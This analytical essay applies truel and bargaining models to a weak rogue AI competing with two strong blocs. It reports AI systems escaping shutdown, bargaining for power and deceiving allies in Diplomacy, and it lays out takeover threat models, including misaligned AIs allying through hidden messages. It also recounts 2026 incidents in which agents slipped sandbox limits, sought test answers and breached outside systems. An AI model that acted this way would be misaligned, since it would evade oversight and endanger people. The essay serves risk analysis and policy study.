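Evidence from Syria fits the theory less well. In a 2019 study of fighting among 30 rebel groups, based on hundreds of claims the groups made on social media, Emily Gade, Mohammed Hafez and Michael Gabbay found that groups were more likely to fight each other if they differed greatly in ideology or in size. In a truel, most of the fighting is between the two strongest players, which are closer to each other in strength. The Syrian pattern looks more like large groups attacking or absorbing small ones, though the study doesn't prove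 this, because the small groups could have started the fighting.

Having an enemy can nevertheless help a group last. Brian Phillips reported in 2015 that terrorist groups with violent rivals tended to survive longer than groups without them. One explanation is that a rival's attacks push civilians to choose a side and give the group's members a reason to stay. This mechanism differs from the truel's because the group benefits from being in the fight. The pattern may also arise because groups likely to last for other reasons have more time to acquire rivals.

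### The Chinese Communists, 1937–1949

The Chinese Communists are probably the best-known example of a weak party that outlasted two far stronger enemies, Japan and China's Nationalist government. When Japan began its full-scale invasion in July 1937, the Communists had fewer than 100,000 soldiers, a few percent of all the troops in the war. By 1949, they controlled the mainland.

The Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, initially gave priority to destroying the Communists, even after Japan, the strongest opponent, had seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1936, two of his own generals detained him in the city of Xi'an and pressed him to form a common front against Japan. Without this intervention, the Communists might not have lasted until the larger war with Japan.

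From 1937, Japan and the Nationalists fought mostly each other, while the Communists recruited and organized in the countryside behind Japanese lines. But after the Communists launched a large offensive in 1940, Japanese reprisals reduced their army and territory. In January 1941, Nationalist troops also attacked one of the main Communist armies and destroyed its headquarters, although the two sides were still officially allies. Japan's last major offensive in China, in 1944, was mainly against the Nationalists. By 1945, the Communists had about a million soldiers.

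The final stage differed most from a truel. The United States and its allies, rather than the Nationalists, defeated Japan, and Soviet troops occupied Manchuria, where the Communists obtained large quantities of Japanese weapons. When full-scale civil war resumed in 1946, the Nationalists still had more than three times as many soldiers as the Communists. A player so outnumbered in a random-order duel would win less than a quarter of the time.

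Rivalry between the stronger sides helped the Communists reach the final duel with a much larger army than they had started with. They gained their strength from territory that neither rival could govern, so delaying the duel helped them much more than it would help a player with fixed marksmanship.

### Islamic State in Syria and Iraq

Islamic State also grew while stronger parties fought each other, but nearly all of them then targeted it. An analysis by the defence information company IHS Jane's found that only about 6% of the Syrian government's counterterrorism operations in the first eleven months of 2014 targeted the group. Islamic State directed about 64% of its attacks in Syria at other non-state groups and only 13% at government forces. The government and Islamic State were therefore both mainly fighting the other rebels.

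Other Syrian rebels had attacked Islamic State in January 2014 and driven it out of much of the north-west, so this was not simply a case of two strong players ignoring a weak one. Islamic State recovered by expanding in the east and in Iraq, where it captured Mosul in June. It then threatened the Iraqi government, the Kurds and the interests of several outside powers.

Over the following years, Iraqi and Kurdish forces, a US-led coalition, Iranian-backed militias, Turkey, and the Syrian government and its ally Russia all fought Islamic State. Many were hostile to each other, and some fought each other at the same time. They did not need a general truce, because most could attack Islamic State while still defending themselves against their other enemies. The group lost Mosul and its Syrian capital, Raqqa, in 2017 and its last territory in March 2019.

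Islamic State was far from the strongest party in total resources, but it had declared its hostility to all the others and was expanding quickly. Its opponents appear to have responded to that threat rather than to its relative strength.

Kress and colleagues interpret the wider Syrian war as the kind of stalemate their model produces when no side can defeat all the others combined. The stalemate lasted until late 2024, when rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus in less than two weeks. The group was a smaller party that had survived the earlier fighting but controlled little more than part of Idlib province in the north-west. It was able to win because other wars had weakened the two allies on which the Syrian government relied heavily. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese movement Hezbollah.

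### Language models

There seems to be no published test of current language models in a truel. The closest is the Battle Royale game in GAMA-Bench, a 2024 collection of game-theory tests by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues. It extends the truel to ten players, all controlled by language models, with shooting accuracies from 35% to 80%. Players take turns and can either shoot at someone or miss on purpose. Those controlled by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rarely aimed at the most accurate player or missed on purpose.

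A weak player would gain less from rivals like these than from rivals who reliably attacked the strongest opponent. But GPT-3.5 reasoned far less well than the models of 2026, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how those models would play. A current model could also recognise the puzzle and recall the standard answer, so a useful test would have to disguise the game or change its rules.

The board game Diplomacy gives models more room to negotiate. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and alliances are not binding. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had several models play against each other. In one game, OpenAI's o3 organized a coalition against the leading player, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 recruited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 by promising a shared draw that the rules did not allow, then betrayed Claude and won.

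The coalition attacked the leader, consistent with the strongest-opponent strategy, and broke up over the spoils, as many human alliances do. However, the winner was the model that organized the coalition rather than a weak bystander. One game can't establish how often models behave this way, and a model's instructions may affect its choice of target as much as the balance of power does. To measure that choice, researchers would need to vary the players' strengths, repeat each game many times and record every attack, as Cole and Hartman did with students.

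## Scenarios with several AI factions and a weaker rogue system

Writers on AI risk have often considered worlds with several powerful AI factions, and some have asked how a weaker rogue AI would fare in such a world. They have mostly used written scenarios, informal arguments and tabletop exercises, which can show that an outcome is conceivable but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

Conclusions about these scenarios depend largely on whether the strong factions fight each other and on what the weaker rogue AI wants. Unlike a player in the classic truel, the rogue AI might be content to survive or to bargain for a share of the resources, and it could then do well even with little chance of winning.

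| Scenario or argument | Do the strong factions fight each other? | What the weak party wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States shelter an escaped AI | They clash, then settle | A share of the resources |
| Rival AIs have to strike early | Yes | To win |
| Misaligned AIs unite against people | No | To survive (humanity is the weak party) |
| One AI stays hidden after a global shutdown | No, and they have switched off their own AIs | To survive, then to win |
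| Many minor AIs exist beside a few large factions | Yes | Many different things |
| A rogue AI attacks and nobody knows who did it | They may, if they blame each other | Unknown |

### An escaped AI that bargains

The most detailed scenario of this kind is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published at the start of 2026. It is a variation on the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, in which one US company has a clear lead. In the new version, two US rivals are only a month behind the leader, and China's top developer is about six months behind.

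The leading company's system, Agent-4, develops long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals. It expects the developers to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading system, Deep-1 (later Deep-2), is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to cooperate. They make themselves so dependent on each other that neither could seize power alone, so neither is tempted to betray the other.

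When a memo about Agent-4's behaviour leaks, the US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's system, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 casts enough doubt on it that human experts can't be sure whether either system is aligned. The president decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders its developer to shut it down. China also freezes its copy of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has escaped to scattered computers.

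Agent-4 is now a rogue AI with very little computing power. It recovers by offering its services to governments that fear American dominance. The United States threatens to punish any country that hosts Agent-4 and offers some of its own computing power to countries that accept inspections. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. As tensions rise, some of them let it control weapons.

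Even with this support, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other. Waiting would lower their odds, because the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 would soon be much more capable than they are. After a military clash that the United States chooses not to escalate, they propose a settlement in which Elara-3 keeps control of Earth, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The three systems design a new AI to enforce the agreement.

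The misaligned systems would probably lose an all-out war, yet they get three quarters of space. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts this because it cares about the people a war would kill, and would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a great power.

### Whether the settlement is plausible

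Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard bargaining model to conflicts of this kind. War gives each side a chance of taking everything but has costs for both, so there is usually some division that both would prefer. Suppose the weaker side would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost the weaker side w and the stronger side s, both as fractions of everything at stake. If each side values resources in proportion to their amount, both prefer a settlement that gives the weaker side a share x whenever

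p − w < x < p + s.

A weak party can get a much larger share than its chance of winning would suggest if it can make war very damaging for its opponent. The weakest player in a truel has no such leverage, because shooting does the shooter no harm and the survivors lose nothing.

If p is 10%, as in the scenario, and x is 75%, then s must be more than 65%. The American side would have to think it worth giving up about two thirds of everything to avoid a war it would probably win. This is more plausible if people care much more about Earth, which they keep, than about distant galaxies.

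Goldstein expects three obstacles to such bargains. The two sides may disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect the bargain later. The two sides may also lack obvious lines at which to stop fighting, because AIs have no cities or territory of their own.

The scenario deals with the last two. The boundary between Earth and space is an obvious dividing line, and a treaty stops the balance of power from shifting by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. Goldstein likewise recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. But the scenario covers disagreements about strength in less detail. In comments published by the AI Futures Project, one reader objected that the misaligned systems would have to prove they had weapons that they were also trying to hide. This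 reader also asked why other countries would sign the treaty without knowing how anyone would enforce it. Another thought the scenario neglected the fight over chip production.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the scenario's sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. He still takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. The main author finds it hard to say whether the deal would hold, and chose the version in which it does largely because that was easier to model. If the deal collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover.

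Agent-4's quarter of space therefore results from one favourable branch. It also depends on Agent-4 being one of the most capable systems in the world when it escapes. Agent-4 lacks computing power but has skills that states and Deep-2 want, and a less capable rogue AI would have much less to offer.

### Rivals that have to strike early

Another argument is that there would be no settlement. Suppose several rogue AIs each want to use all the world's resources for a different purpose. Each is a mortal threat to the others as well as to people. A rogue AI becomes stronger by waiting, but meanwhile developers keep releasing new AIs that may become rivals.

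In a simple version, a rogue AI's chance of final victory is P/N, where P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of AIs, including itself, that would then fight for control on equal terms. The AI should wait only while P is growing faster than N. For example, suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year. If the AI waits almost seven years, until P reaches 100%, its chance of final victory is about 6.8%. If the growth rates are swapped, its chance never exceeds the initial 1%, so it should attack immediately.

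A weak player in a truel can usually wait for its rivals to eliminate each other, because no new players join in the meantime. New AIs can appear while a weak rogue AI waits, so the AIs that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack early. Most of their attacks would fail, and people would have plenty of warning that something was wrong.

The argument assumes that rogue AIs can't make deals. Critics reply that two AIs could divide the world in proportion to their strength, or build a successor that pursued both of their goals. Supporters answer that neither could trust the other to keep such a deal. They describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs like these:

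| | The other AI waits | The other AI strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This AI waits | 50 each | 10 for this AI, 51 for the other |
| This AI strikes | 51 for this AI, 10 for the other | 20 each |

With these numbers, striking is always better, but only by one point if the other AI is waiting. If a surprise attack had more than about a 3% chance of failing and leaving both AIs with 20, each AI would do better to wait if the other was waiting. The conclusion that rogue AIs are bound to fight therefore holds only if surprise attacks are very reliable.

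Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study how timing affects such attacks. In their basic model, the first powerful AI tries to disable every potential rival as soon as it can. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack time and defence time are how long it takes to prepare an attack or a defence, and lag is how far the next AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 15 days behind, the second AI is ready in time. If an attack takes 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, it has no chance.

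A weak AI loses its usual protection in this model because an attack that disables everyone at once removes C along with B. A latecomer is also the least likely to have a defence ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think such an early victory is fairly likely, partly because attackers tend to have the advantage in cyberspace when neither side has invested much.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a world with several superintelligent AIs safer for people than a world with one. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single AI gives humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. A large population of AIs would almost certainly include some that are aligned, and people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. A weak rogue AI could gain influence the same way. Their main worry about such a world is a long war among the AIs in which humans become collateral damage.

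### Strong systems that unite against the weak

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that playing misaligned AIs off against each other, which some people hope would keep them safe, would fail even if the AIs had no loyalty to one another. Humans are the weak party in this scenario, in the same position as C when A and B agree to a truce.

The post compares people to a tribe that tries to profit from the rivalry between two colonial powers by offering to help one against the other. But the two powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe, and they understand each other much better. They soon work out what the tribe is doing, and because each can offer the other something more valuable than the tribe's help, they make a deal at the tribe's expense.

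Superintelligent AIs might also be able to hide messages in ordinary text, inspect each other's code to check that promises were sincere, or predict each other's decisions because they reason in similar ways. These abilities would help them overcome the prisoner's dilemma that stops A and B from sparing each other in a truel. According to the post, these abilities are plausible, but better communication alone would be enough.

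Readers replied that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some native peoples did much better than others, partly because of the allies they chose. They also argued that not all the AIs would be misaligned, and that the partially aligned ones would probably form a coalition with people. Another objection was that many AIs will handle one short task at a time and remember nothing afterwards, which would give them little opportunity to conspire.

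The argument could help or hurt a weak rogue AI. The rogue AI could communicate with the strong systems as easily as they communicate with each other, so it would not be excluded for the reason that people are. But the strong systems would include it only if they wanted something from it, since including it would otherwise leave less for them.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three colonial expeditions to question the idea that conquering the world requires more power than everyone else combined. Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires with small forces, and both depended on large numbers of local allies. Agent-4 similarly recruits states that fear the United States.

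Critics of the comparison point out that smallpox, which Cortés had not planned, had devastated the Aztecs and their army. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, calls the cases suggestive and says they prove nothing about AI. The cases were also chosen because the outsiders succeeded, so they can't show how often a small force wins by exploiting other people's conflicts.

### One AI that stays hidden

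A rogue AI might face no strong AI rival if people switched off all the others. In a 2026 post, the AI researcher Krueger describes a tabletop exercise held in Washington about a year earlier, with former officials and well-known AI thinkers among the players. When an AI openly went rogue, the players shut down AI around the world. This took several months, during which a very capable AI hid on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

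One reason was that the players had switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it, whereas in a truel C still has to beat the survivor. However, the players judged what would happen next without playing it out, so the exercise is evidence only of what informed people expect from such an AI.

Krueger thinks that someone's copy of a superintelligent AI is almost certain to go rogue unless development changes course, and that the danger depends on what opposes it. One reason for optimism is what the researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. If developers can build aligned AIs, those AIs can copy any strategy a rogue AI might use, so each side's prospects should depend on its resources. In truel terms, a rogue AI's chance of winning would roughly equal its share of the resources.

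Krueger doubts that people would let aligned AIs compete so freely. People might insist on AIs that follow simple, predictable orders, and these could be too slow against an opponent without such limits. The AI Futures Project adds that misaligned AIs can break laws, act without permission and concentrate on the attacks that are hardest to defend against. But aligned AIs don't have to maintain a false story about their goals, and people who trust them can give them more computing power. A rogue AI could therefore do better or worse than its share even if the stronger factions weren't rivals.

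### Minor AIs beside a few large factions

A different tabletop exercise suggests that small AIs matter little while large ones are running. In this game, the Chinese government was unusually competent and worried about AI, while other players acted roughly as expected. The AIs won easily. One player thought the AIs could gain control early through persuasion, because they advised everyone important and exploited every conflict between people.

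The game included thousands or millions of AI factions with similar abilities, because the same model can pursue different goals for different users. But the five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. One organiser said it was reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat the world as having one to four AI factions and many minor AIs. The minor ones could cause trouble or warn people but had no significant power.

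These proportions came from the game's assumptions, so they don't confirm that real AI factions would be so unequal. The organiser also thought that AIs available to the general public could have changed the outcome if there had been a pause. That fits Krueger's exercise, in which a shutdown removed the large systems and left a small one free to act.

A pause doesn't have to favour a hidden AI. In an earlier game, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The results may have differed because Krueger's players acted only after an AI had gone rogue, but two games with different players and rules aren't enough to establish that.

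A minor AI's strength also depends on whether it has allies. Copies of one misaligned model might share long-term goals even if they work for different factions. A rogue copy could then have allies inside the strongest factions, so counting only the computers it controlled would greatly underestimate its strength.

### An attack that nobody can attribute

In most truels, everyone knows who fired. A rogue AI could sometimes act without anyone knowing it was involved, which might start a conflict between strong factions that would otherwise have left each other alone.

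*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at the research organisation RAND, each with 10 to 16 participants playing senior US national security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

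The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that wrongly blamed China might retaliate against the country whose help it most needed. The exercises had no players representing China or other AI factions, so they can't show whether such a mistake would have led to war.

Remaining unidentified also gave the AI agents time to spread. Many players thought that by the time they knew what they were facing, an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted the government to prepare by making critical infrastructure more resilient, planning how to find and shut down compromised systems, and learning to analyse unfamiliar AIs quickly.

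## What the models imply for a rogue AI with two percent of resources

Suppose two blocs control 55% and 43% of the world's resources for building and running AI, and a rogue AI controls the other 2%. If strength is proportional to resources and only one side can win, the rogue AI's chance of winning ranges from zero to about a third, depending on the model.

| Model | What the blocs do | Rogue's chance of winning |
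| --- | --- | --- |
| Random-order truel | Aim at random | 2.0% |
| Random-order truel | Attack each other | 3.9% |
| Random-order truel | Attack the rogue first | 0.09% |
| Random-order contest with five equal blocs | Attack each other | 9.3% |
| Simultaneous truel, accuracies of 55%, 43% and 2% | Attack each other | 34% |
| Simultaneous truel, accuracies a tenth as high | Attack each other | 6% |
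| Random-order truel, winner absorbs the loser's strength | Attack each other | 3.1% |
| Random-order truel, loser converts to the winner's side | Attack each other | 0.3% |
| War with one-for-one losses | Attack each other while the rogue waits | 0% |
| War under the square law | Attack each other while the rogue waits | 0% |
| Coalitions that need a majority | The larger bloc eliminates both others | 0% |
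| Unaimed prize contest | Compete for the prize | 0% |

These numbers illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how a share of the world's computing power translates into a chance of destroying a rival. A real contest might also end in a settlement, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, or never become a fight.

The rogue's chance is well above 4% in only two kinds of contest. In the first, there are many blocs, so the last one standing is fairly weak. With five equal blocs, the survivor has 19.6 units to the rogue's 2, and the rogue's chance is 9.3%. It would fall to 4.8% if winners absorbed the losers' strength. More blocs would help the rogue only up to a point, because with eight or more, each would do better to shoot at the rogue than at another bloc. The second is a simultaneous truel in which the blocs can destroy each other in a single exchange. The rogue loses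 most of the benefit of this when attacks usually fail.

Attrition between the two blocs lets the rogue win only if they are almost equal in strength. Under the square law, the larger bloc still has 34.3 units after beating the smaller one, and easily defeats a rogue that waited. The rogue wins by waiting only if the blocs are within 0.04 percentage points of each other. With one-for-one losses, the larger bloc has 12 units left, and the rogue wins if the gap between the blocs is less than 2 points. The rogue's support as an ally also matters only if the gap is less than 2 points, since otherwise the larger bloc can defeat the other two combined. A bloc that can do this is also dominant in the model of Kress and colleagues.

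In the unaimed contest, each unit of effort costs a player more the fewer resources it has. If this unit cost is inversely proportional to resources, the rogue drops out. It would need more than 24 units of resources for competing with these two blocs to be worthwhile. But a rogue with no other use for its resources would spend them all and win 2% of the time.

### What a truce is worth to the blocs

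The next table gives each side's chance in the random-order truel. The rogue always aims at the larger bloc.

| | Smaller bloc attacks the rogue | Smaller bloc attacks the larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger bloc attacks the rogue | Larger 55.0%, smaller 44.9%, rogue 0.09% | Larger 30.9%, smaller 67.1%, rogue 2.0% |
| Larger bloc attacks the smaller | Larger 77.2%, smaller 20.8%, rogue 2.0% | Larger 53.1%, smaller 43.0%, rogue 3.9% |

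A truce against the rogue gains each bloc about 2 points compared with open fighting. If either bloc broke the truce while the other kept it, the bloc that broke it would gain about 22 points and the other would lose 24.

The threat of renewed open fighting could sustain the truce only if each attack by the larger bloc had less than about a 4.6% chance of destroying the smaller one, and each attack by the smaller bloc had less than about a 3.6% chance of destroying the larger one.

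These incentives look very bad for cooperation, but they depend on three assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that the blocs are trying to eliminate each other. The second is that attacking the rogue uses up effort a bloc needs against its rival. The third is that each bloc cares only about its own victory, so losing to the rogue is no worse than losing to the other bloc.

### Rivals that compete without fighting

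Governments in 2026 treat AI as a contest with other states. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the US Department of War agreed in May to put the systems of eight leading AI companies on its classified networks. In June the president signed an executive order meant partly to keep the United States the global leader in AI. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

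Neither country is trying to eliminate the other, and the laboratories are trying to outsell each other. Most of what they do resembles unaimed effort. When a laboratory trains a better model to stay ahead of a competitor, it also gets further ahead of any rogue, and a government that secures its networks against foreign hackers also makes them harder for a rogue to enter. The 3.9% figure therefore doesn't describe the present rivalry, but it would start to apply if the blocs began using their AI systems to disable each other's.

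Export controls are an exception because they target one rival. If they slow China down, a rogue's share rises without the rogue doing anything, which is the same side effect economists found in models of sabotage. The effect is small here. If the 43% bloc lost a tenth of its resources, the rogue's share would rise from 2.0% to 2.1%.

### Shared alerts and audits

The Paris Call is an attempt at joint defence without several of the strongest players. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists its November 9 signatories as nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

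The signatories of the Paris Call commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. For incidents in which developers lose control of an AI, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", which wouldn't cover a copy running on somebody else's computers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

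Even a weak alert system could help a government avoid blaming its main rival for an attack by a rogue AI. Alerts can also make a truce easier to keep, because a truce requires each side to see whom the other is attacking. But the declaration doesn't commit anyone to act against a rogue, and alerts don't reduce the 22 points a bloc could gain by breaking a truce.

The United States has its own arrangement with six companies that signed a White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines they accepted in December:

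| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

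These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges also require far less trust than a truce does. A company that checks its own models for signs of trouble doesn't have to stop competing or rely on a rival to do the same, although the checks may slow it down. All five pledges are meant to stop rogue AIs from appearing, and none covers what the companies would do together if one appeared anyway.

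The government task force behind these deadlines is also building a system for laboratories to warn it early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

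### Agents that entered outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people would notice a rogue AI and how hard it would be to remove. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the largest, which began inside OpenAI, where AI agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access found ways around both restrictions.

On May 12, one agent left a note for others in a service that stored software packages. Agents turned this service into a message board, and by late May they were also using it to reach the internet. In early July, their activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, but by July 8 the agents had a new one.

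Many of them were stuck on a cybersecurity test and looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 11, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets.

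OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the crash in July didn't know about it. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI began a full investigation only after another alert on July 19, almost ten weeks after the first message.

Hugging Face was quicker, detecting the intrusion within five days of the break-in, partly by using language models to sort through security alerts. It had removed the intruders by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, but it didn't yet know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

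Anthropic looked for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. A wider search in August found a fourth incident, from January. In these tests, the models had internet access by mistake, although they were told they had none.

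| Incident | Who noticed | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents communicate and reach the internet | OpenAI staff and monitoring tools | Weeks, and almost ten weeks for a full response |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Five days at most |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in a later review | Up to about three months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | Anthropic, in a second review | About seven months |

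The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything. But when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it.

None of these was a rogue AI of the kind in the example. Each Claude model was working alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Some OpenAI agents drifted from their own tasks towards gathering access for what they called the "swarm", but the original aim was to pass a test. The models were also running with fewer safeguards than released products have. These cases took months to discover when nobody was looking for them, and an AI trying to stay hidden would presumably be harder to find.

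### Whether removing a rogue needs a truce

Once defenders knew what to look for, they could usually act alone. Hugging Face is tiny compared with either bloc in the example, but it closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without waiting for anyone to stop competing.

Hugging Face ran into one obstacle when it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. Their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the work. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 is Chinese. An American laboratory's agents had attacked, and the victim defended itself with technology from the rival bloc. Competition between the two blocs had made that model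 available without any agreement between governments.

OpenAI's response disrupted its own work more, delaying its main training runs and, as of late August, the release of its next model. A laboratory in a close race might hesitate to accept such delays if its competitors kept going. This is a small version of the blocs' dilemma, although OpenAI was dealing with its own agents and had little choice.

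In the truel, the rogue is exactly as hard to hit as a bloc. The next table relaxes that assumption and gives the rogue's chance of winning when the blocs attack only each other until one of them is gone.

| Chance of a shot hitting the rogue, compared with a bloc | Rogue's chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as high | 0.4% |
| The same | 3.9% |
| Half as high | 7.6% |
| A tenth as high | 29% |

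In all four cases, each bloc still does best by shooting at the other first. Outcomes differ because of the final duel, where a fragile rogue loses almost immediately and an elusive one gets many shots at its opponent. Rivalry between the blocs only doubles the rogue's chance, so how hard the rogue is to find and remove could easily matter more.

The incidents don't settle which row is most realistic. The agents were hard to notice but easy to remove once found. OpenAI could stop its test runs and lock away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the AI mainly responsible, apparently because that model was still running on OpenAI's computers. Removing copies from computers in several countries would be harder, particularly if some governments wanted to keep them.

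A bloc can hunt the rogue without a truce if it uses police, security companies and computers that it doesn't need against its rival.

### Whether it can grow while the blocs ignore it

A rogue AI might grow stronger while the blocs fight. If it grew from 2 units to 10 before the final duel, its chance of winning would rise from 3.9% to about 17%. To have an even chance, it would have to grow more than twentyfold to match the surviving bloc.

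In a random-order truel, the blocs should keep attacking each other until the rogue AI overtakes the smaller one. Real blocs would probably react sooner, as Islamic State's opponents did.

An AI can copy itself much faster than an army can recruit, but every running copy needs a computer. Copying therefore doesn't increase the rogue's share of resources unless it also gets more hardware, for example by stealing it, earning money or finding a government willing to host it. Copies do protect the rogue, since an opponent has to find all of them to eliminate it.

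The 2026 incidents included some of the steps a rogue AI would need to take to grow. OpenAI's agents found stolen or exposed credentials, took control of other people's machines and shared what they learned, so that separate test runs could combine their computing power. They also recovered from a partial clean-up within days. But some got in each other's way, and at least one complained on the message board that others were ignoring its requests to pause. Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself out of its test environment in any of the first three incidents.

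That is evidence that AI agents can gain access to computers, but a rogue AI would also have to keep control of them after their owners started looking for it. In the Hugging Face case, the owners took back control within days.

A hidden rogue also doesn't need the blocs to be rivals, because it has time to grow even in a peaceful world if nobody knows it exists. Agents at OpenAI had weeks to explore its systems because staff misread the warning signs, and the organisations that Claude entered weren't distracted by a war.

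### Whether the victor takes the loser's computing power

If the winner of the fight between the blocs absorbs the loser's resources, the rogue's chance falls from 3.9% to 3.1%. In the version Amengual and Toral studied, where losers change sides and become as persuasive as whoever converted them, it falls to 0.3%.

Like converts, captured AI chips can quickly add to the victor's strength. The victor can run its own models on them as soon as it has working access, whereas a conquered province may take years to become useful to its new ruler. The comparison with converts isn't exact, but it suggests that if one bloc defeats the other, the rogue could face an opponent much stronger than either bloc was at the start.

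Whether chips would survive to be captured probably depends on who is fighting. Within its own country, a government can transfer chips without fighting. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US president uses emergency powers to sell most of the leading company's computing power to its competitor. Seizing a data centre in another country would usually mean occupying territory, and bombing it would be easier. A war that destroyed chips on both sides would resemble attrition, and the rogue AI would benefit if its own computers were away from the fighting.

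Capture can also help the rogue, and a real rogue could take some of a bloc's computing power without defeating the bloc. OpenAI's agents gained control of machines at two companies, and both went on operating normally.

### Whether aligned blocs would want the rogue gone

So far each bloc has cared only about winning. Blocs whose AI systems are aligned with human interests might see a rogue victory as far worse than a victory by the other bloc, which would change their incentives.

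Suppose a bloc values its own victory at 1, a victory by the rogue at 0 and a victory by the other bloc at v. If the larger bloc attacks its rival instead of the rogue, its own chance of winning rises by 22.2 points and the rival's falls by 24.1 points. It should therefore attack the rogue first if

0.241v > 0.222,

which means that v must be above 0.92. The threshold for the smaller bloc is the same to two decimal places. Above it, attacking the rogue first is the better choice whatever the other bloc does, so neither needs to trust the other.

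Leaders could assign a value of 0.92 to the rival's victory without being friendly toward the rival, because the value is relative to the rogue's victory. They would have to think that losing to the rogue instead of the rival is about 11.5 times as bad as losing to the rival instead of winning. Leaders who expected a rogue's victory to kill everyone might easily think so. Leaders who thought of the rogue as a powerful criminal gang, or who feared conquest by the other bloc almost as much as extinction, would not.

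If only one bloc feels this way, its chance of winning falls sharply. When the larger bloc attacks the rogue and the smaller one attacks the larger, the larger bloc's chance drops from 53.1% to 30.9%. The rogue's chance is then 2.0%, equal to its share of resources. An aligned bloc would therefore want to know whether its rival is also aligned. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, even a week of tests by the two leading AI systems couldn't settle this.

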